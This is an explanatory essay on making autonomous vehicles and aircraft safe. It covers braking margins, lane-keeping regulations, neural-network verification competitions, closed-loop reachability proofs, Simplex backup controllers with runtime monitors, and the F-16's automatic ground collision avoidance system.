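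That reply is correct about the driver's hands and eyes, but the regulation states that current systems can't directly assess whether the driver is thinking about driving. A person can look straight ahead with both hands on the wheel while planning dinner.

Alerts are also limited to problems that the car has detected. If its software steers towards a barrier without detecting the error, no takeover request sounds, and the driver has to notice the mistake without help. Assistance systems need a human supervisor mainly to catch mistakes of this kind.

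## What can be settled before the system runs?

A speed limit or a thicker vessel wall works even if nobody notices anything wrong. At design time, engineers usually prefer to remove the hazard, then to limit the energy or speed, then to add safety margin. They rely on a proof or test of the controller last.

The measures are ordered by how much each depends on the controller. A plant that stores no chlorine can't release any, whatever its computer commands. A narrow filling pipe keeps the inflow low even if the computer opens the valve fully. A safety margin protects against wrong commands up to a certain size. A proof about the controller helps only if the real machine and its surroundings match the proof's assumptions.

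The reliability of a safety measure also depends on how engineers build it. Tesla enforces its 10 mph limit on remote driving in software, so a software fault could remove it. A motor too weak to exceed 10 mph would keep the limit despite such a fault, but the car also has to drive at normal speeds.

Removing the hazard is difficult when the hazard is a learned controller's own unpredictability. Varshney suggests using only models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome. Otherwise a steering network might learn to follow a guardrail that stood beside every road in its training data. This removes one source of error, but the car can still leave the road, so the measure is much weaker than using helium instead of hydrogen in an airship.

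### Buying time with speed and distance

Suppose a car's sensors see 50 m of clear road and its brakes can slow it at 6 m/s². From a speed of v m/s, the car needs v²/12 metres to stop. It can travel the rest of the 50 m before the brakes take effect, so it has 50/v − v/12 seconds to detect an obstacle and start braking.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance to spare | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
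| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 16.7 m | 0.83 s |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.8 m | 31.3 m | 2.1 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 41.7 m | 4.2 s |

Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s makes the time left before braking must begin two and a half times as long, because the car needs less distance to brake and takes longer to cover the distance that remains. A surprised driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react can stop in time at 15 m/s but not at 20; the limit is about 17 m/s. Above 24.5 m/s, braking alone takes more than the available 50 m, so no safeguard that relies on braking can prevent the collision.

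At 20 m/s, another 13 m of clear view would also give the surprised driver enough time. Engineers often express such reserves as a safety factor, which Varshney defines as the ratio of the greatest load that doesn't cause failure to the load in the design. The car at 20 m/s has 1.5 times the distance it needs for braking, but the extra distance gives the driver only 0.83 seconds to react.

None of this uses up reaction time, but the lower speed makes the trip longer. A kilometre takes 67 seconds at 15 m/s and 50 seconds at 20 m/s, so driving at the lower speed adds 17 seconds to every kilometre, including the many on which nothing goes wrong.

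The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping ties a vehicle's top speed to its sensor range. Even after years of wear, the sensors must reliably recognise objects at 46 m for a top speed of 60 km/h and at 150 m for 130 km/h. The rule assumes braking at 5 m/s². After subtracting the braking distance, the remaining range gives the system 1.1 seconds to react at 60 km/h, but only about half a second at each of the listed speeds from 80 km/h upwards. That is enough time for a computer to detect an obstacle and start braking, but not for a surprised driver.

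If the road is slippery, the system has to lower its own top speed. If the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², the top speed for the same 150 m sensor range and half-second delay would be a little over 100 km/h.

The rule sets the gap to the vehicle in front in seconds. At 60 km/h, a passenger car must keep at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead, and a heavy vehicle 2.4 seconds. If both cars brake equally hard, the one behind can start braking up to 1.6 seconds later without a collision. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² and the one behind at 6 m/s², the same 26.7 m gap allows a delay of only about 1.1 seconds.

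### Which cut-ins must the car survive?

A following distance doesn't help much when another vehicle moves into it. Some cut-ins are so close that nothing could prevent a collision, so the regulation has to state which ones an automated car must handle. It uses the time to collision, meaning the distance to the other vehicle divided by the closing speed. The car must avoid the collision if, when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking,

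time to collision > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v_rel is the closing speed.

The first term comes from braking. A car that slows at 6 m/s² closes the gap by v_rel²/12 metres before it matches the other vehicle's speed, and dividing by v_rel gives v_rel/12 seconds. That leaves 0.35 seconds to get the brakes working. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle is slower and keeps its speed, and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The system therefore has at least 1.07 seconds from the first visible movement to full braking.

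If a lorry at 80 km/h pulls out in front of an automated car at 130 km/h, the closing speed is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. The threshold is then 1.16 + 0.35 = 1.51 seconds, or a gap of 20.9 m. If the lorry pulls out 25 m ahead, the car must avoid it. If the gap is only 15 m, the formula does not require the car to avoid the lorry, and a car that brakes exactly as the formula assumes would hit it at a closing speed of about 30 km/h. Even then, the system must not simply switch itself off.

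A surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react from the first visible movement would need about 27 m to avoid a collision. So between 21 and 27 m, the regulation requires the automated car to avoid a collision that this driver would have.

The formula gives engineers a target before they build anything, but it depends on assumptions about the road and the traffic. It doesn't cover a lorry that cuts in and then brakes. If the tyres grip only well enough to brake at 4 m/s², the car in the example needs 29 m, so it hits the lorry 25 m ahead after all.

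### What a proof about one network covers

Speed limits and margins don't show what the controller will do. If an engineer wrote the controller as a formula, the largest command it can give is often easy to derive. If the controller is a neural network, researchers use verification tools, which they compare in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks, each of which consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The tool must either prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the range or find an input for which it doesn't.

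A condition might require a braking controller to brake whenever the car ahead is 10 to 20 m away and the closing speed is 5 to 10 m/s. A proof covers every combination of distance and speed in those ranges, which testing can't do because there are infinitely many.

The usual method calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of every neuron, layer by layer. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the bounds show that the value going into a neuron lies between 2 and 5, the neuron will pass it on. If it lies between −1 and 3, the neuron could do either, so the method must use a looser bound that covers both possibilities or split the problem into two cases. Splitting on 30 such neurons could produce over a billion cases.

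Loose bounds also come from treating connected values separately. Suppose two neurons both carry the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the next neuron subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that treats the two inputs as independent calculates a range from −1 to 1. This over-approximation is cautious, because the calculated range always contains the true one, though it may prevent the tool from proving a property that does hold.

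Eleven teams entered VNN-COMP in 2026, compared with the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. Teams earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, a sensible penalty because a false proof is worse than no proof.

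One benchmark tests whether small changes to the pixels can change the answer of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In some tasks only one pixel changes, and in others all 150,528 input values do. The time limits for a whole benchmark may total at most six hours, for example 100 tasks of 3.6 minutes each. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify. The α,β-CROWN team had to cut its two image transformers down to two and three layers, and these networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Each task has a time limit of 100 seconds and lets a pixel change by no more than 1/255 of its brightness range.

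A proof about a large network in a benchmark may establish less than the network's size suggests. The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 tasks, made from three networks, three photographs for each network and five sizes of pixel change. Solving them all would establish only how the networks treat images very close to nine photographs. Fog, dirt or a different country changes an image far more than the tasks do. The most accurate network recognises 96 per cent of German signs, 88 per cent of comparable Belgian ones and 82 per cent of Chinese ones.

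Aircraft collision avoidance suited the early research better, because the networks are small and their inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, were among the first that researchers verified, and they remain a benchmark in 2026. A typical property is that the network advises a sharp right turn whenever an intruder is close and approaching from the left. Proving this doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other, because that also depends on how quickly the unmanned aircraft turns and what the network advises a second later.

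### What a proof about the whole loop covers

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) distinguishes open-loop proofs, which cover only the network, from closed-loop proofs, which also cover the machine's motion. In a closed-loop proof, the tool starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions and speeds within some range. It bounds the commands the network could give in those states, uses the equations of motion to calculate every state that could follow, and then repeats the process from those new states. If none of the calculated states is unsafe, the machine is safe for the time covered by the calculation.

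Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 closed-loop problems. One problem tests VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu and advises a pilot every second to climb, descend or carry on. It consists of nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons. In the test, the pilot's aircraft is descending towards another aircraft 129 to 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for the next ten seconds.

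CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, settled each version in less than a quarter of a second. For a pilot who follows the advice with medium acceleration, CORA proved the system safe at descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. With the least favourable allowed acceleration, only the slowest descent was safe.

The calculation used for the car's braking also explains this pattern. The aircraft has 29 to 33 feet of room. At the least favourable acceleration, a quarter of gravity, stopping a descent of 19.5 feet per second takes 24 feet, while stopping one of 22.5 feet per second takes 31, which is too far from the closest starting position. At the medium acceleration, stopping a descent of 22.5 feet per second takes 27 feet, and stopping one of 25.5 takes 35, which is more than the aircraft ever has. At 28.5 feet per second, even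 the strongest permitted pull-up needs 38 feet. No advice from a network could pass that case, but a limit on the descent rate near other aircraft would prevent it from arising.

The condition concerns only altitude, however, and the violations aren't collisions, because the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally when the ten seconds end. A tool checks the condition that people wrote down, which may be stricter or looser than what they care about.

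The calculations get harder as the period gets longer. Suppose a car starts up to 1 m to either side of its intended line, and each steering correction removes a tenth of the deviation. The car is then at most 0.35 m off after ten corrections and at most about 5 mm off after 50. Now suppose a tool bounds the deviation and the correction separately, with the deviation between −1 and 1 m and the correction between −0.1 and 0.1 m. Because the tool doesn't track how the correction depends on the deviation, it must allow for a correction in the wrong direction. Its bound therefore grows to 1.1 m after one step, 2.6 m after ten and 117 m after 50.

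Real tools keep track of most of these connections, but any they lose at one step make the starting set for the next step larger. One such tool, CORA, could not determine whether a simulated spacecraft stayed within its speed limit for 40 seconds while docking. The simulated runs looked stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the calculated set "explodes over time".

| Problem | Controller | Period | CORA's result | Computing time |
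|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another that brakes | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Proved | 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 412 s |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved | 2.3 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Undecided | 95 s |

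These controllers are tiny compared with VGG-16, and the proofs cover only short periods. In the car-following problem, the front car brakes at about 2 m/s² from 32 m/s and would take about 16 seconds to stop, but the proof covers only the first five seconds. That is long compared with the one second in which a steering fault can carry a car out of its lane, but very short for a tank that takes ten minutes to overflow.

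A proof can avoid the time limit if the tool divides the possible states into a finite number of cells and calculates which cells can lead to which. If no path leads to an unsafe cell, the machine stays safe indefinitely. But each additional quantity multiplies the number of cells. With 100 divisions per quantity, two quantities need 10,000 cells, and the quadrotor's twelve would need 10²⁴.

Better tools for neural networks won't necessarily fix the closed-loop problem. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), most of the relevant error in these benchmarks comes from the equations of motion. In one problem with a 500-neuron controller, only seven neurons were initially uncertain in the way that requires splitting. The paper's experiments with controllers that work from camera images, however, took 120 hours on a large graphics processor.

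A proof about a system that uses a camera also requires a mathematical description of what the camera will see. For an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, researchers trained a second network to generate the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The tool can then analyse both networks as one. The resulting proof is about generated images, so it applies to the real taxiway only to the extent that the generator can reproduce what the camera will see there.

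### Training with a limit on harm

Engineers can try to make a controller safe while it learns, instead of checking it once it is finished. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this as constraining the results of learning in advance. In reinforcement learning, a controller tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training raises the probability of the actions that earn more reward. A safety constraint adds a second score, which rises with events such as leaving the lane. Training then looks for the highest average reward among controllers that keep the average of this second score below a limit.

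The weakness is that the constraint limits only an average. Suppose a crash counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, and the limit is 0.001. A controller that crashes once in a thousand runs satisfies the constraint. A thousand vehicles making ten trips a day would average ten crashes a day, and the constraint would not make any of them less severe.

The average harm per run limits how often bad runs can happen. If harm is never negative and its average is d, at most a share d/c of the runs can cause harm of c or more. For example, if a car leaves its lane by an average of 0.02 m per run, at most 2 per cent of runs can go a metre or more outside. But the average would also be 0.02 m if one run in 500 went 10 m outside and all the others stayed in the lane.

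The limit also applies only to the mix of situations in the simulator. If the simulator never includes icy bridges, crashes on them add nothing to the average. People also experience only a small number of actual trips, and Varshney points out that the harm in a small set of real cases can be far greater than the expected harm, even for a model with the lowest possible expected harm.

His alternative is to train for the worst conditions. The engineer lists what is uncertain, such as the mixture of cases the model will meet, and looks for the model whose worst result across those possibilities is least bad. This protects against an unfavourable mixture, but each result is still an average over the cases in that mixture, so a single run can go badly.

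The robot in the table shows a more direct use of training. Its ordinary controller learned from single states, while its second learned from whole sets of possible states at each step. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to prove the ordinary controller safe, but 2.3 seconds for the second, which is about 180 times faster. The guarantee comes from the proof done after training, and it covers every run from the chosen starting positions. Engineers who intend to verify a controller have good reason to train it this way, although results from one small robot can't establish how well the method works on larger machines.

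### The world outside the model

Engineers must do all the safety work in advance for the failures that BMW's designers gave 0 milliseconds. When harm is slower, work done at design time still has the advantage of using none of the time available to respond. For example, a proof about a braking controller is finished before the car is driven, so the car at 20 m/s still has its full 0.83 seconds to detect an obstacle and start braking.

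A proof applies to a model of the machine, so it may not hold for the machine in operation. Some differences between the two are small and technical. Immrax, one of the four closed-loop tools, models every controller as adjusting its command continuously, but the real ones do so at intervals of up to a second. Many methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules because rounding could change whether a borderline input counted as a violation.

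Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (October 2026) worry about larger differences. Their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, covers vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. They argue that architecture, testing and verification together still leave a "residual assurance gap", because surroundings change, sensors are uncertain and models are incomplete.

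They give the example of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene. A planner can then make no errors in working from that description and still drive into the pedestrian, while every proof about the planner remains correct. Somebody also has to turn a requirement such as "maintain a safe distance" into a precise condition, and may overlook a case that later matters.

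They recommend proving what has a precise specification, such as a small safety component or the interface between perception and planning, and adding a monitor and a simpler verified controller for use in operation. They don't think a general-purpose model must be completely verified before it is used. The agenda contains no experiment that measures the gap, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether the remaining risk is large or negligible for a particular machine. The argument that some gap remains still seems sound, because no amount of computing can check an assumption about a road that nobody has described.

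Engineers can reply that they don't have to describe every road, because they can restrict the machine to a narrow operating domain, the set of conditions in which it may run, and make the model fit that domain well. Zheng and colleagues accept part of this argument, since their plan moves on to more capable models first within explicitly specified domains. The competition results also support it. CORA could prove that a controller balances a pole on a moving cart only after its developers cut the range of starting values to 40 per cent in each of four dimensions. The proof covers only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6 per cent, of the original starting states, but that is enough for a machine that always starts within them.

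An operator can choose where a laboratory cart starts, but keeping a car within the conditions it was designed for is harder. The United Nations rule for lane keeping excludes most crossing traffic before the journey begins by limiting the system to motorway-like roads. Because people sometimes walk on motorways, the rule also requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. Above that speed, it requires only strategies to reduce the chance of a collision.

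Driving conditions can also change during the journey, when rain sets in or the lane markings disappear. A rule that limits the car to certain conditions is set at design time, but the car has to detect while it is moving that those conditions no longer hold. Engineers can prepare for that moment, for instance by calculating which states the car can still recover from. Detection takes time, and at 130 km/h the car travels 36 m every second.

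## When must a backup controller take over?

When a car leaves the conditions its engineers planned for, a backup controller must take over while the car can still stop or steer clear. A car travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² needs 109 m to stop. If the backup starts braking at that speed 50 m from a stopped lorry, it can only make the crash less severe, however carefully engineers have verified it.

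Engineers often handle the switch to a backup with the Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller that has not been fully verified with a simpler one that has. The Boeing 777 uses the same idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the aircraft's main controller is highly optimised, while a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

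### How Simplex works

At each step the main controller, which may be a neural network, calculates a command. The backup calculates its own, often as simple as full braking. A monitor then predicts the state the main controller's command would lead to. If the backup could still prevent harm from that state, the main controller's command goes to the actuators. If not, the backup's command goes instead, and the backup keeps control until the machine is well away from danger.

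A backup controller's recoverable set is the set of states from which it can prevent harm. It excludes some states in which nothing bad has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup before the car leaves the recoverable set, which may be long before it reaches the wall.

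In the check described by *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a command from the main controller passes if the backup could still recover the machine by taking over one control period later. If the machine starts in a recoverable state, every command that passes leaves it in another recoverable state, and a command that fails never reaches the actuators. The argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural network used as the main controller without repeating the proof. This is a great advantage because verification tools can prove so little about large networks.

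Hobbs and colleagues recommend using the simple backup controller all the time if it can do the job, because Simplex adds cost and more parts that can fail. Simplex is useful when the backup can keep the machine safe but can't do its work, as when a delivery vehicle's backup can only brake.

### Which states can the backup recover from?

Engineers can find recoverable states with a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that keeps falling while the backup is in control. If the number starts below 1, it stays below 1. So if every state with a number below 1 is harmless, they are all recoverable. The monitor only has to evaluate the formula, which takes almost no time.

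In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, the backup pulls a weight back like a damped spring. Suppose the weight must stay within 1 m of its resting position and move no faster than 1 m/s. For a displacement p and a velocity v, the function is 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v². At 0.8 m and 0.2 m/s it equals 0.84, so the state is recoverable. At 0.8 m and 0.6 m/s it equals 1.26, so the monitor would switch to the backup. But the equations of motion show that the weight would get no further than 0.94 m under the backup, so the main controller could safely have kept control a little longer.

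A common complaint about Simplex is that a cautious boundary wastes the main controller's performance. Reachability analysis can set a less cautious boundary by calculating which states could follow under the backup, as the closed-loop tools did for neural networks. Engineers can do this in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup while the machine runs. The simulation must reach a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a car at rest, without passing through a harmful one. The simulation would have shown that the weight was recoverable at 0.6 m/s.

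Simulating during operation takes more computing time, and errors in the model add up over a long simulation. Calculating everything in advance avoids the delay but can be impossible for machines with many interacting quantities. Hobbs and colleagues suggest combining the two methods because calculating a larger set of safe states in advance shortens the simulation needed later.

A backup controller doesn't always need to be proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that instead checks each plan while the machine runs. If a new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the machine can follow the last plan that passed. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s steered by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

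### How far from the obstacle?

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the edge of the recoverable set is a distance. Suppose the car is travelling at speed v when the monitor calls for the backup, and the backup's brakes take effect after a delay Δ. In the worst case the main controller accelerates the car at a during the delay, so the car covers vΔ + ½aΔ². It is then travelling at v + aΔ, and braking at b takes another (v + aΔ)²/(2b). The monitor must therefore switch when the distance to the obstacle is no less than

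vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b).

For a car at 10 m/s, with a = 3 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², this gives:

| Delay | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.02 m | 8.84 m | 9.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 5.38 m | 11.02 m | 16.4 m |
| 1.0 s | 11.50 m | 14.08 m | 25.6 m |

Each extra tenth of a second of delay adds at least 1.5 m to the stopping distance. The car covers about a metre in that time, and the speed it gains adds half a metre to the braking distance. Acceleration also shortens the time available in the earlier example of a car at 20 m/s with 50 m of clear road. That car had 0.83 seconds to start braking if it held its speed, but has only 0.53 seconds if a faulty controller is accelerating it at 3 m/s².

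The delay includes the computing time, the lag of the brakes and the wait for the next check, since the car may cross the switching distance just after a check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a general way to allow for such a delay. Engineers multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of a time step, and shrink the recoverable set by that amount.

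A slow monitor also limits how fast the car may travel. With 16.4 m of clear road, a car may travel at up to 10 m/s if its backup acts after 0.5 seconds, or 13.1 m/s if it acts after 0.1 seconds. A faster computer or quicker brakes can therefore recover some of the performance lost to cautious switching.

Underestimating the delay is worse. If engineers allow for 0.1 seconds and the backup actually takes 0.5, the car starts braking with only 4.5 m left and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h.

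The formula also needs correct measurements. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 2 m, a car with a delay of 0.1 seconds switches at 7.9 m instead of 9.9 m and hits the obstacle at about 4.9 m/s. Engineers can add the largest expected error to the switching distance, which makes the monitor switch even earlier. This doesn't help if the sensors miss an obstacle, because the monitor then has no distance to compare.

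### When the neural network answers late

Neural networks usually run on software designed to be fast on average, so an occasional answer can take much longer than the rest. For *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built two machines whose monitors check for late answers as well as dangerous states.

Both controllers run on one chip, in two isolated domains. A hypervisor, a program that divides a computer among several operating systems, gives each domain its own processor cores and memory. One domain runs the neural network under ordinary Linux, and the other contains the backup, the monitor and the connection to the motors. If Linux freezes or an attacker breaks into it, its commands still have to pass the monitor before they reach the motors.

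The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a horizontal arm turned by a motor. The controller must move the arm to keep the rod upright. The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. In 10,000 measurements, the whole exchange with the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest finished 24 microseconds before the 4-millisecond limit. The monitor's check of whether the state was recoverable added less than half a microsecond to the delay.

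No answer missed the deadline, so the measurements don't show how well the pendulum stays balanced when one does. They also cover only 40 seconds of operation, or 10,000 control periods of 4 milliseconds, while a full day of balancing takes 21.6 million periods. With such a small margin, some late answers seem likely, and the backup has to be able to handle them.

Nesti and colleagues approximate the recoverable set with a Lyapunov function, xᵀPx, where x lists the two angles and their speeds and P is a table of weights. The backup takes over when the function's value reaches 1. After a strong push, the neural network brought the pendulum close to falling, and the backup restored its balance.

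Strictly, the monitor should use the predicted next state, because between two checks a bad command could carry the pendulum past the boundary. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time, arguing that the calculated boundary is cautious enough without it. When they varied the model's parameters by 5 per cent, they found no unrecoverable states on the boundary, though they acknowledge that such sampling isn't a guarantee.

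Nesti and colleagues tested the second machine, a rover that can travel at about 3 m/s, in a 20 m corridor with two bends. Its lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, delivers ten measurements a second, so the loop runs every 100 milliseconds. They chose three zones by experiment instead of calculating a recoverable set. The backup limits the rover to 1.5 m/s in the outer zone and 1 m/s in the middle one, and stops it in the inner one.

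The zones slowed the rover enough to prevent a collision when it was heading for a wall at close to full speed. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond period. The experimenters also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyber-attack. The rover weaved along the corridor but finished the course, because the backup slowed it whenever it got close to a wall.

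These were demonstrations, so they don't give a failure rate, but they clearly illustrate a drawback of caution. Nesti and colleagues made the side zones smaller because the corridor was only about two metres wide and large zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered this safe because the network normally drives at no more than 1 m/s.

### Giving control back

If the main controller regained control as soon as the machine returned to a recoverable state, a persistent fault could immediately push the machine out of that state again. Control might then switch between the main and backup controllers many times a second, which would wear out the actuators and give passengers a rough ride.

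Switching repeatedly between two controllers can make a machine unstable even when either controller alone would steady it. Suppose x and y are a machine's deviations from its intended state. At each step, controller A halves both and then adds twice the old y to x. Controller B halves both and then adds twice the old x to y. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, controller A alone lets x rise to 2 before both deviations shrink towards zero. Controller B alone halves y at each step. If the two take turns, starting with A, y reaches 4.25 after two steps and about 19 after four.

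The usual remedy is to keep the backup in control until the machine is well inside the recoverable set. In the pendulum, the neural network regains control only after the value of xᵀPx falls from 1 to 0.1. Each deviation is then no more than about a third of its value at the boundary in the same direction, and the region where the network can resume is only 1 per cent of the set's four-dimensional volume. For the rover, a person must acknowledge a stop before the network can drive again. Such rules prevent rapid switching but keep the less capable controller in charge for longer.

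### Choosing among several backups

A second backup lets the main controller keep control in more situations, because only one of the two has to be able to recover the machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. Both backups steer towards a point further along the path, one at 1 m/s and the other at 1.5 m/s. The slower one can recover from more states, and the faster one gets the robot back to the path sooner.

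When the main controller fails, the slower backup can begin the recovery and the faster one can finish it. The monitor switches backups only if the new one has a shorter guaranteed recovery time, so it can't alternate between them.

To calculate the recoverable sets, Jäger and colleagues first look for an ellipsoid of states around the path in which neighbouring trajectories always converge. They then divide the other states into small cells and use reachability analysis to keep the cells from which the backup reaches the ellipsoid without exceeding the 1 m limit. They do this separately for gentle and sharp bends in both directions. While the robot drives, the monitor uses only the results for the bends just ahead. A single set covering every possible bend would be smaller, so the monitor would have to switch to the backup earlier.

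The calculation took about 100 minutes for each backup on a laptop, but the robot doesn't have to repeat it. Over 81,749 decisions on the robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

In simulation, Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds and ran each arrangement 1,000 times. With the slower backup alone, the robot was on average 0.406 m off its path when the backup took over. Adding the second backup raised this to 0.439 m, only about 8 per cent further. The robot stayed within the 1 m limit in every run, and the monitor had to predict only one control period ahead.

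On the real robot, one period was far too short. The table gives the largest deviation from a circular path across three different curvatures.

| Prediction | Slower backup | Faster backup | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The proof assumed that the robot responds to commands immediately, and it left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. These effects made the real robot drift further before the backup could turn it around. Predicting 0.75 seconds ahead allowed for them, but Jäger and colleagues found that value by trial, and the proof doesn't cover it.

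Adding the second backup also caused a problem. At 0.5 seconds, each backup kept the robot within the limit when it worked alone, but with both available, the robot exceeded it in 3 of 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues found that this happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster backup. They then let a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, steer the robot around an urban track with a prediction of 0.6 seconds. They reported that the robot strayed at most 0.41 m in three runs, excluding the start and finish. This is encouraging, but three runs can't show that 0.6 seconds is always enough.

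Aircraft can need several backups for a different reason, because they have several hazards to avoid. ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, includes a design with multiple recovery functions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first edition was based on Simplex, and the second also allows designs that correct a command instead of switching controllers.

Two recoveries may conflict, for instance when an aircraft must climb to avoid the ground but a no-fly zone lies ahead. A modular design deals with the more urgent danger first and may enter the zone as a result. An integrated design can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

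### Why the F-16 waits

The US Air Force began installing a system of this kind on its F-16s in 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is designed to stop pilots from flying controllable aircraft into the ground, which the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives as the cause of 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities. The system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

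In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot couldn't respond to the cockpit warning or to his instructor, who was shouting over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

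The collision-avoidance system could have acted earlier, but fighter pilots often dive and fly low on purpose. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

The designers based the system's wait on the time left until the last moment when pulling up would still avoid the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. The system thus waits until the pilot's failure to pull up is evidence that something is wrong. It takes over while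 a person could still recover the aircraft, though a surprised pilot would have little time to react. At the average rate of descent in the 2016 dive, an aircraft loses more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling. It always recovers by rolling the wings level and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots already know this manoeuvre from training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity helped pilots trust the system.

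Switching this late requires reliable information about the aircraft. If the navigation unit failed and gave the wrong attitude, the system might roll an aircraft that was in no danger upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and doesn't start a recovery if it detects a failure, even though this leaves the pilot without protection.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, one more of each than the Air Force Research Laboratory counts. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also gives 12 F-16s and adds three F-22s. In two of the rescues that Popular Science describes, the pilots had passed out, and the system activated at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

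The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. The count of saved aircraft can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

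## Can each command be corrected before it reaches the machine?

A safety filter changes each of the main controller's commands as little as safety requires. If a neural network commands a car to accelerate at 3 m/s² when anything above 1 m/s² would be unsafe, the filter sends 1 m/s² to the motor. Commands that are already safe pass through unchanged. The main controller stays in control, whereas a backup controller would take over the whole task even if a command was only slightly too strong.

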